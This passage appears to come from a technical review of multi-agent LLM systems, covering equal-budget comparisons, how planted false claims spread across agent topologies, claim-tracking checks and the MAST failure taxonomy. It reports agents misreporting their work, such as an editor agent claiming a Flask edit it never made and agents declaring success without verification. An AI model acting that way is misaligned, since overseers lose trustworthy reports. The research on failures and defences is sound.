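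For example, one question was whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would win by more than 7.5 points. The agents had no useful evidence, and four designs gave a probability of 50%. The pipeline gave 25%, and the Bills did win by more than 7.5 points. The pipeline's forecaster had received an analysis that contained no evidence, and the design gave it no way to send the work back. A gate after the research stage could have checked whether the researcher had found anything. The pipeline still had the best average score, so the lack of such a check hurt its score only on some questions.

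The opposite problem appeared in a question about the price of oil, where the answer was yes. The ensemble gave yes a 58% chance, the orchestrator 55% and the pipeline 85%, but peer critique ended at 12% and consensus at 15%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov interpret this as debaters abandoning a correct minority view under pressure to agree. The final forecasts fit that explanation, but they come from separate groups, so they don't prove that one of the debaters started out right.

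A third question was whether an actress would be nominated for best actress, and she was. Four of the five designs gave forecasts of 83% to 87%, but the consensus group started with differing views and settled on 35%.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

A designer can ask a single model several times and take the most common answer instead of using a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. A multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but the advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the single model could answer several times.

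In one of the nine studies, for example, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared three methods across 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The vote used only the answers that the debaters had given before the debate began, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points.

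The vote was also much cheaper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

single answers, where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. The second term is the cost of reading the other agents' messages. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 single answers.

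Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies a rule to comparisons with unequal budgets. If a single agent matches or beats a team without using more resources, coordination has brought no gain. The rule credits a team's win to coordination only if the single agent had at least as many resources. By this rule, the near-equal averages in Kim and colleagues' study are good evidence against a general benefit from teams. The 80.8% gain in finance is harder to interpret because the centralised team may have had a larger budget.

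Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families on questions that required several facts in sequence. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent has an advantage as long as it makes good use of everything in its context, because each message to another agent can lose information. Their argument also implies that teams become competitive when a single agent can no longer use its context well.

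Discussion can help most when agents know different things. If they all have the same evidence, as in the forecasting study, their messages cannot add information about the answer. The finance workers each gathered their own evidence. But having different evidence does not guarantee that discussion will help. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a question among agents running on an open model, their debates produced fewer right answers than guessing among the four options would have.

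### Newer models and larger teams

Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied teams with explicit review steps in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They began with a single agent on Terminal-Bench. The three-agent team added a tester that could send work back to the solver. The five-agent team also had an approver that judged the final result and could return it to the solver or the tester. The seven-agent team divided the work further.

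| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The stronger model gained from the tester and hardly at all from the approver. With seven agents, it ran out of time on about 50 tasks per run instead of three. The weaker model gained nothing, although its single-agent score was far below 45%. A team may therefore need models good enough to do and judge the work, as well as a task that leaves room for improvement.

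These results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, whose centralised GPT-5 mini team solved 15% of their Terminal-Bench tasks while the single agent solved 30%. Sander and colleagues used the whole benchmark and repeated each test at least three times, so their figures are less sensitive to chance. Their agents took turns in a fixed order with optional returns, which may suit command-line work better than dividing it among parallel workers. But Sander and colleagues did not match compute between the teams and the single agent, and even the three-agent team wrote about twice as much text.

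The approver rarely returned work. With GPT-5 mini, it did so in only 19 of 257 runs, although the five-agent team failed about two thirds of its tasks. Sander and colleagues suggest that once the tester has accepted the solver's reading of a task, the approver has little basis for disagreeing. They recommend instructing reviewers to look for faults. Adding reviewers also did not make results more repeatable. Fewer than half of the tasks that a team solved at least once were solved in all of its runs, and the same was true of the single agent.

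Much larger teams can do better when the limit is time instead of tokens. *Agensh* (2026) reports tests with GPT-5.6 Sol on five long programming tasks, each with a six-hour limit. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with 8, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On the pandoc task, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024.

Kim and colleagues had expected a limit of three or four agents because, with a fixed budget, each agent in a larger group would have too little left for reasoning. The two findings are compatible because 128 agents can do far more computation in six hours than one can. The *Agensh* result therefore shows that extra agents can turn a larger budget into better work before a deadline, but not that they use the same budget better. The single agent also averaged well below 45%, where Kim and colleagues would expect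 more room for a gain.

For some of the largest multi-agent projects, nobody has tried the same work with a single agent. For example, *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run at a leading AI company in which researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another.

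## How one error spreads through a group of agents

Kim and colleagues found fewer factual errors in teams whose agents checked each other's work, but averages don't show whether an agent that reads an error corrects it, ignores it or builds on it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through several multi-agent systems and counted the agents that accepted each claim. This count differs from trace-level error amplification.

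### Adoption and false consensus

In their definition, an agent has adopted a false claim if it states the claim as true or produces output that depends on it. Suppose a team's notes contain the false claim that a program needs version 2 of a library. An agent that writes "install version 2" has adopted the claim, and so has one that writes code for version 2 without stating the claim. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

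Error coverage is the share of agents that have adopted a false claim. A system reaches false consensus when coverage rises above a chosen level and stays there for a set number of rounds.

Agents can also agree on a falsehood without passing it on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can reach a false consensus. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake separately, or they may move towards what looks like the majority view. Changing which agents read each other's messages can affect only the second.

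### One outdated notice in six frameworks

In six frameworks, with three or four agents each, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), and 89.2% had in LangChain. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the spread.

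The topology affected how fast the error spread. In chains it advanced one agent at a time, and in stars it reached all the workers once the central agent adopted it. In full meshes it reached every agent within three messages.

Where the error started mattered even more. In the two star-shaped systems, an error that began at the central agent reached every agent. An error that began at a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it had to get past the central agent first.

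These results measure how far an error spreads after an agent accepts it, not how often agents accept errors. Models tend to give more weight to their own instructions than to messages from other agents. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. The exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where the claim reached the final result in 46.7% of runs.

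Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) also found lower rates in *AgentCollabBench*. They planted a false statement in one agent's context and had a model judge the later responses. The statement influenced 17.7% of those responses with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.3% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Topology made a significant difference for only one of the four models tested, Llama.

### The threshold for growth

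Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*. In the next round

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here β is the probability that an upstream agent holding the error passes it on in one round, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that already hold the error and keep it. The second covers agents that pick it up from at least one of the agents *j* whose output they read. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads the output of four agents that hold the error, at least one of them passes it on 84% of the time (1 − 0.63⁴).

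While few agents hold the error, these chances roughly add up, and the equation simplifies to

*s*(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] *s*(*t*)

where *s* lists the probabilities for all agents, *I* is the identity matrix and *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another. The long-run growth of this system depends on the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*).

If every agent forwards each note it receives to all of its readers and keeps no copy, the spectral radius is the average factor by which the number of notes grows per round in the long run. In a full mesh of five agents, every note becomes four each round, so the spectral radius is 4. In a two-way star with four workers, a note at the centre becomes four notes, and each worker then sends one back. The number of notes at the centre grows fourfold every two rounds, or by an average factor of 2 per round, so the spectral radius is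 2.

An error therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. It spreads if this is more than 1, meaning that

βρ(*A*) > δ

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times per topology.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.000 |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.982 |
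| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.920 |
| Layered with lateral links | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the links | – | 0.823 |

The star and the mesh are far above the threshold. Agents almost never dropped the error, so even a tiny β would have been enough for it to spread. In the mesh, β would have had to fall to about 0.6% to stop the growth.

### Why the threshold fails for a chain

The layered graph doesn't fit the rule. According to the paper's appendix, it is a one-way chain in which each agent writes only to the next. In the picture above, the note moves down the line and disappears after the last agent, so the spectral radius is 0. Under the rule, the error should not grow, but 92% of agents ended up with it.

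This is because the spectral radius describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop. A chain has no loop, but an error can still visit every agent once and stay with each one if agents rarely drop it. If the error has one chance to spread at each handoff and β is 0.92, it reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time (0.92⁴), and average coverage is 85%. Repeated chances in later rounds raise both figures. For a pipeline, multiplying the handoff probabilities is a better guide to spread than the threshold.

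The same problem affects every graph without loops, including those in MacNet and in the study by Shen and colleagues. These graphs all have a spectral radius of 0, no matter how densely their agents are connected.

The fitted numbers also deserve caution. The "error" was a meaningless random codeword, so the coverage figures measure how often agents repeated a string. The researchers fitted two parameters to only four points per curve, so a close fit is not surprising. β was supposed to describe the agents rather than the graph, but it ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 across topologies, so a designer can't measure it in one topology and use it to predict how an error will spread in another.

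The model's predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points for false claims in realistic tasks, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

### A ranking that came out backwards

In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) tested a related measure, the spectral radius of a different matrix that adds up influence along paths of every length and gives longer paths less weight. This radius was 1 for a chain and 10 for both a star and a mesh, so the chain should be the most stable.

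Teams of agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then updated a record of three values over 12 steps. The chain, the topology rated safest, had the largest cumulative error, averaging 2,094 over 100 trials, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Parks and Alharthi report that the predicted ranking was perfectly inverted, but the star and mesh tie on the predicted measure.

Their explanation is that each agent adds a small random mistake of its own. Averaging *k* independent answers divides the typical mistake by √*k*, so the chain should have twice the error of the star and mesh, which combine four answers at each step. Its measured error was 1.7 to 1.8 times theirs. But the chain also used only 12 model calls per run, compared with about 60 for the star, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the graph.

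The order changed when the researchers introduced one error from outside by adding 15 to a starting value. The error shifted the final value by 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. Combining answers helps when agents make separate mistakes, but not when they have all read the same wrong number.

### When one supporter is not enough

Xie and colleagues' model treats each upstream agent as a separate chance of infection, so the first supporter of a false claim has the largest effect and each additional supporter adds less. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) instead measured the probability that an LLM would agree with a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston after being told how many of its ten peers had accepted it.

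The probability that an agent would accept a claim usually rose little with the first few supporters, then steeply. For a plausible claim, it reached 50% with three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones. Agents whose instructions described them as credulous gave in to a single peer, while those described as highly sceptical never did.

Clustered networks can be riskier than random ones. In groups of 30 agents, a claim of borderline plausibility reached 67% of a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours tend to be each other's neighbours, and 43% of a random network with the same number of connections. The random network would rank as at least as dangerous by spectral radius. An agent in a cluster is more likely to hear the claim from several neighbours at once, which matters only if agents need several supporters before they accept a claim.

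Banerjee and Moghaddas also gradually added agents that never gave up the claim, until the whole group believed it. The group kept believing it even after the researchers stopped holding those agents to it.

Xie and colleagues had made a similar argument about late correction. In their test, intervening at steps 2, 4 and 6 left 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. That count would grow with time in any system where the error persists, so it measures how much work must be redone but not whether agents resist correction. Banerjee and Moghaddas test resistance directly, though only with two small models.

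The communication graph may hardly matter in long discussions. Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence after reading a peer's message, then used the results to simulate groups of up to 10,000 agents. The graph's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where the groups ended up. The wording of the messages and each model's own drift explained far more.

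A small drift in confidence can make a group certain of a claim if the drift is always in the same direction. If each exchange raises the group's average confidence by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30% reaches 100% after 70 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true. With four of the eight models, the simulated groups became confident of false claims on every graph. Topology mattered more in Xie and colleagues' study, possibly because the runs lasted only a few rounds, when the graph still determined who had seen the claim.

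### Sparse and dense graphs

Removing connections between agents can contain errors, but it can also block correct information, which travels along the same connections. Shen and colleagues measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents answering multiple-choice questions. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 questions the team had got wrong. In both cases they recorded how often the team's final answer flipped.

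A wrong answer did the most damage in the fully connected graph, and moving to a chain reduced its effect by up to 19%. The real difference is probably larger, because the measure gives less weight to agents with many connections. But a right answer also had 10.5% more effect in the full graph than in the chain, and accuracy was highest in graphs with a density between these two. Two existing methods for learning a sparse graph did no better than random graphs of moderate density.

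Sparse graphs can also lose instructions that keep a system safe. In one example from Mazumder and colleagues, a configuration manager passes on the name of a verified software image, a security auditor names a different one, and a deployment engineer has to combine the two. The engineer produces a valid file that omits the verified image.

To measure such losses, they planted an identifier and recorded how far it travelled. With GPT-4.1 mini, it travelled almost all the way in fully connected teams, 78% of the way on average in branching trees, and 50% of the way in graphs where separate branches merged. Across the four models, each handoff in the merging graphs lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as a handoff in a chain. A merge is therefore a good place for a quality gate that checks whether every required constraint is still present.

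In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) asked whether one graph can satisfy both needs. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own, then takes a majority vote of its answer and its neighbours' answers. If the answers are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time.

Errors limit how many neighbours each agent can have. Suppose an agent holds a false claim, and each neighbour receives an average of 0.12 effective exposures to it before the agent corrects itself. If a neighbour adopts the claim with probability *q* per exposure, an agent with *k* neighbours passes it to 0.12*qk* of them on average. This number must stay below 1 for the error to die out.

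| Probability of adoption (*q*) | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Limit set by errors | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 or more | below 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 or more | below 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 or more | below 12.5 | none |

If agents are too easily persuaded, no graph is good enough, and the designer has to make them more sceptical or speed up error correction. The range of suitable graphs is probably narrower than the table suggests, because models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the accuracy gained from extra neighbours.

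The upper limit assumes that every connection carries the same exposure. If a sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, extra connections no longer increase the error's early growth. LLM agents usually send the full message to every reader, so equal exposure seems closer to practice.

Niu and colleagues also ran six agents on grok-4.3. The average number of neighbours that adopted a false answer rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, which is one third of the neighbours each time. But the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. The result therefore comes almost entirely from the set-up and is only weak evidence about errors that arise naturally.

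### Faulty agents in older systems

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the finding that chains resist errors. The researchers made one agent faulty in each of six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either changed the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages.

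| Structure | Systems | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat (agents talk to each other as equals) | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5% |
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-Collaboration | 23.7% |

(These are the figures in the final version's abstract and results. Its conclusion still gives older ones for the hierarchical structure, 12.1% and 9.2%.)

The two studies differ in what the agents do. Shen and colleagues' agents all answer the same question, so a later agent can ignore a bad answer and use its own. In MetaGPT, only the engineer writes the code, so if the code is wrong, the next agent has no other version to use. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the success of hierarchies to the top agent usually seeing several answers to the same question. With only two systems per structure, other differences between the systems may account for part of the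 gap.

Errors near the start of the work did more harm. On short programming problems, MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Errors also reduced performance more in programming (22.6%) than in translation (4.7%), where a small mistake spoils less of the result.

Obvious errors sometimes helped. In one CAMEL conversation, an inserted bug led the other agent to ask for a correction, and the programmer then fixed an older bug as well. Subtle errors were harder to catch, especially when a code comment marked the problem as already fixed.

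Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. Self-Collaboration scored 76.2 on the programming problems without a faulty agent and 43.3 with one. Challenges alone raised the lower score to 70.7, the inspector alone raised it to 74.4, and both together raised it to 75.0, which recovered 96.4% of the loss.

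### Tracking where claims came from

Xie and colleagues built a more detailed kind of inspector. It sits between the agents and keeps a record of every claim, including who made it and which other claims support or contradict it. The agents and their connections stay the same. Each message goes through the following steps:

1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. A second, smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. Supported claims pass, and contradicted ones go back to the sender with the evidence against them.
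3. Claims that are neither supported nor contradicted count as uncertain. The cheapest mode forwards them with a warning. The middle mode verifies those from influential agents, such as the centre of a star, and the strict mode verifies all of them.
4. The sender rewrites the message, up to a set number of times. After that, the software removes any claims that still contradict the record and sends the rest.

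The researchers tested this check in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and some of the tests used claims worded to seem credible. They compared the check with agents reviewing their own messages, a guardrail that judges whole messages, and a control on which agent may act next.

| Check | Result free of the false claim | Result usable and free of it | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
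| Claim tracking, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Whole-message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control on the next agent | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The checks in the last two rows stopped many errors, but they usually stopped the work too, so counting infected results isn't enough. Claim tracking can remove one bad sentence and let the rest of the message through.

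The 89% is an average for the mode that uses the fewest tokens, and that mode's worst combination of framework and wording reached only 58%. Strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens to gain five percentage points, so it makes sense mainly where a single false claim could do serious damage.

Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the ability to block messages or send them back, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no check at all. The detection-only version still used almost five times as many tokens. Similarly, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a final check that no agent could act on made almost no difference.

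The check mainly slows the spread rather than stopping it. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. But βρ(*A*) was still 0.12 above δ, so by the researchers' criterion the error would keep growing, at first by about 12% per round. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a defence that does stop the spread. It verifies claims, lowers trust in unreliable agents and isolates some of them. With this defence, each adoption of a false claim caused an average of 0.81 new adoptions, down from 1.08, so false claims die out.

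Claim tracking also depends on an accurate record. If the software confirms a false claim early, it will treat later corrections as contradictions and send them back. Xie and colleagues verified uncertain claims against a knowledge base they built themselves, which may have made the task easier than it would be in a new field.

Finally, the check examines only messages, so an agent with its own command line still needs a separate gate, such as a rule-based check, before its commands run.

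## What failed runs show about missing and weak review

Xie and colleagues planted errors and followed them from agent to agent. Records of ordinary runs show which mistakes agents make on their own, and which of those mistakes get past a review. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 such records into a taxonomy called MAST, which several later studies reuse.

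### Labelling 1,642 runs

Six experts first read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They started without a list of failures, noted whatever went wrong, compared it across systems, and stopped when new traces revealed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces over three rounds, revising the definitions as they went. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

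OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection, which covers seven systems. Its kappa against human labels was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and about one in six of its labels matched no human label. The shares below are therefore accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to rank failure modes with similar shares.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
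|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
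| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. They also depend on which runs the researchers collected. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, and 200 of those 760 came from CodeLlama-7B, a small, weak model.

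Verification failures are the smallest group, but review matters more than their share suggests, because when an agent disobeys the task specification, the user gets the wrong program only if no later check catches the mistake.

### Three ways for a check to fail

An agent stops too early if it ends the work before reaching the goal. In one run of HyperAgent, a software repair system, the editor agent reported a change to the web framework Flask that it had never made. Another agent's test exposed the missing edit.

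Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewers verified code incompletely, checking only whether it compiled or still contained "to do" comments, even when their prompts asked for a thorough review. One of ChatDev's chess programs passed such checks but was unusable, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

Incorrect verification means that a check reaches the wrong conclusion. MetaGPT also wrote a chess program whose code for finding valid moves covered only pawns. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each tried one legal move and checked that the program allowed it, so a program that lets any piece move anywhere would pass all five.

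The same failure occurred in a conversation between agents about a maths problem. A painter has to paint 12 rooms at seven hours each and has finished five, so 49 hours of work remain. One agent answered 14. It then reviewed another agent's correct solution and objected that the calculation should be 84 − 35 = 49, "not 84 − (7 × 5) = 49", which is the same calculation. It rated its confidence in this feedback at 10 out of 10 and kept its answer of 14.

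### ChatDev and MetaGPT under outside testing

The systems in the study failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These results are from 2025, mostly with GPT-4o, and most systems had their own set of tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The range also excludes a result from another part of the paper, where AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, failed on only about 15% of a set of school maths problems.

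The researchers had ChatDev and MetaGPT write the same 30 programs, such as tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, chosen to be fairly easy. The published breakdown of successful and failed runs is consistent with 20 failures for ChatDev (67%) and 18 for MetaGPT (60%). A first count in early 2025 put the failure rates at 75% for ChatDev and 34% for MetaGPT, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Manus, a commercial agent, failed on 40% of the same programs.

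When both systems used GPT-4o on a larger set of 100 programs, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's operating procedures keep agents to the specification, while ChatDev's separate review and test phases catch more errors. Tests with two open models show when this explanation holds. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each failure occurred.

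| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Stopping too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |
| All 14 modes, average per run | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

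With the stronger model, Qwen, ChatDev's agents almost always kept talking after they should have stopped, while MetaGPT's pipeline often ended before the work was done. One would expect the first failure from a design based on conversation and the second from one based on a fixed sequence. ChatDev, which has extra review phases, also had far fewer verification failures than MetaGPT. This advantage disappeared with CodeLlama, probably because the model was too weak to review anything.

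### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's product officer sometimes closed a discussion before the chief executive agreed. They first rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for edge cases. In a second version, they changed the topology so that work could go back for revision. The process ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed the program satisfied all reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds. The paper also describes this version as adding a check of the task's overall goal.

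| Version of ChatDev | 32 small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The review loop raised the number of working programs from 8 to 13 out of 32, a gain of 15.6 percentage points. With so few tasks, some or all of that gain could be due to chance. The version with the loop still failed on 19 programs. Because it limits the number of rounds, it can also still output a program without approval, as the original could.

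A similar trial on AG2 is more reliable because it used 200 maths problems and six repetitions. A new prompt with a verification step raised GPT-4's score from 84.75% to 89.75%. A team with a separate verifier, the only agent allowed to end the conversation, scored 85.50%, not a significant gain over the original. With GPT-4o, both changes helped equally. A separate verifier therefore gave no advantage over better instructions. The new prompt also explained how to answer problems with missing data, so the verification step may not account for all of the gain.

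### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not remove these failures. They argue that organisations of capable people also fail if their structure is flawed, and they note that ChatDev improved with the same model. That improvement shows that design matters for a given model, but it doesn't show how much a better model would have helped the old design.

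Another response is to use a single agent instead of a team. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, concludes from recent coding agents that a team is the wrong tool for focused programming. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that single agents did about as well as most teams on average, and better once the agents were strong enough. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) proposes routing some tasks to a single agent and others to a team.

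A single agent has no colleague to ignore or withhold information from, so many of the failures in the second group disappear, but it can still check its own work badly. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent was built on OpenAI's Codex and ran on three newer models.

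| Model | Average recall (share of correct answers found) | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The strongest model had fewer kinds of failure per failed run, but incorrect verification was the best predictor of failure across all three models. With Gemini, it was 52% more frequent in failed runs than in successful ones, because the agent tended to declare success without checking that the fault was gone. Sebin and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish only with evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert.

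The open-model results for MetaGPT also support this. Switching from CodeLlama to Qwen cut its failures outside verification by 81%, but verification failures fell only from 137 to 130 per 100 runs. In ChatDev, which has review and testing phases, the same switch cut verification failures from 161 to 29 per 100 runs. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and another model labeled the failures, but it suggests that a better model improves review mainly when the system's design includes a review step. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right.

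### Symptoms and causes

A MAST label describes what an agent did, which may not be why the run failed. In two HyperAgent runs, an agent worked out a possible fix and didn't pass it on to the planner. The annotators labelled one case as withholding information and the other as the agent acting against its own reasoning. Either failure could have come from the prompt, the message format or the model.

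Failure labels also occur in successful runs. In the 30 programs above, incorrect verification appeared in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. A faulty check does no harm if the work happens to be right. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as a fatal flaw in one place and a recoverable one in another.

Later users have not always kept to the original definitions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov matched the pipeline's unfounded forecast about the Buffalo Bills to poor output checking. They found no exact match for the consensus group that settled on 35% for the actress, so they used the closest code, withholding information, but described it as agents interpreting the same target differently. Counts from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

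To find a cause, researchers have to change something and run the system again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, look for the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success:

*t*\* = min {*t* : the run succeeds after a correction at step *t*}

The method works as follows:

1. An analyser model reads the failed trace, the error messages and the correct solution.
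2. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't give away the answer.
3. The system runs again from that point.
4. If the new run succeeds, that step is the decisive error. Otherwise the analyser moves on to the next step.

The researchers also inserted faults into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, because they knew what had caused those failures. Reading a trace is a poor substitute for such tests. In earlier work, strong reasoning models that only read the traces generally identified the decisive step less than 10% of the time.

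This method can miss failures of review. Suppose a programmer introduces a bug and a reviewer misses it. Correcting either step would save the run, but the method attributes the failure to the programmer's step because it came first. If the design has no reviewer, there is no review step to correct. The most direct way to test the effect of a missing review is to add one and compare many runs, as Cemri and colleagues did on a small scale. *DCFA* (2026), a more recent paper on attributing failures, still calls why agent systems go wrong a critical research gap.

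### Systems that choose their own topology

Methods such as AFlow learn a design from examples instead of having a person draw it. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether the learned designs work on other kinds of tasks. It used AFlow and AgentDropout, which starts with a full mesh and removes connections. Both ran on GPT-oss-20B, a small open model. The table shows AgentDropout's accuracy in percent.

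| Trained on | Law | Detective puzzles | Multi-step questions | Science | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective puzzles | 53.4 | 47.9 | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 72.5 |
| All six mixed | 60.2 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

In one of the worst failures, the design trained on true-or-false common-sense questions scored almost nothing in law and science. One of its agents answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. A simple gate that checks the form of the answer would have caught this error.

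Other evidence for poor transfer is weaker than So and colleagues suggest. They cite the law-trained system's drop from 63.5% in law to an average of 55.8% in other subjects, but those subjects may be harder. Systems trained specifically on each of them averaged 56.3%, only 0.5 percentage points more than the law system. Training on a mixture of subjects also worked reasonably well.

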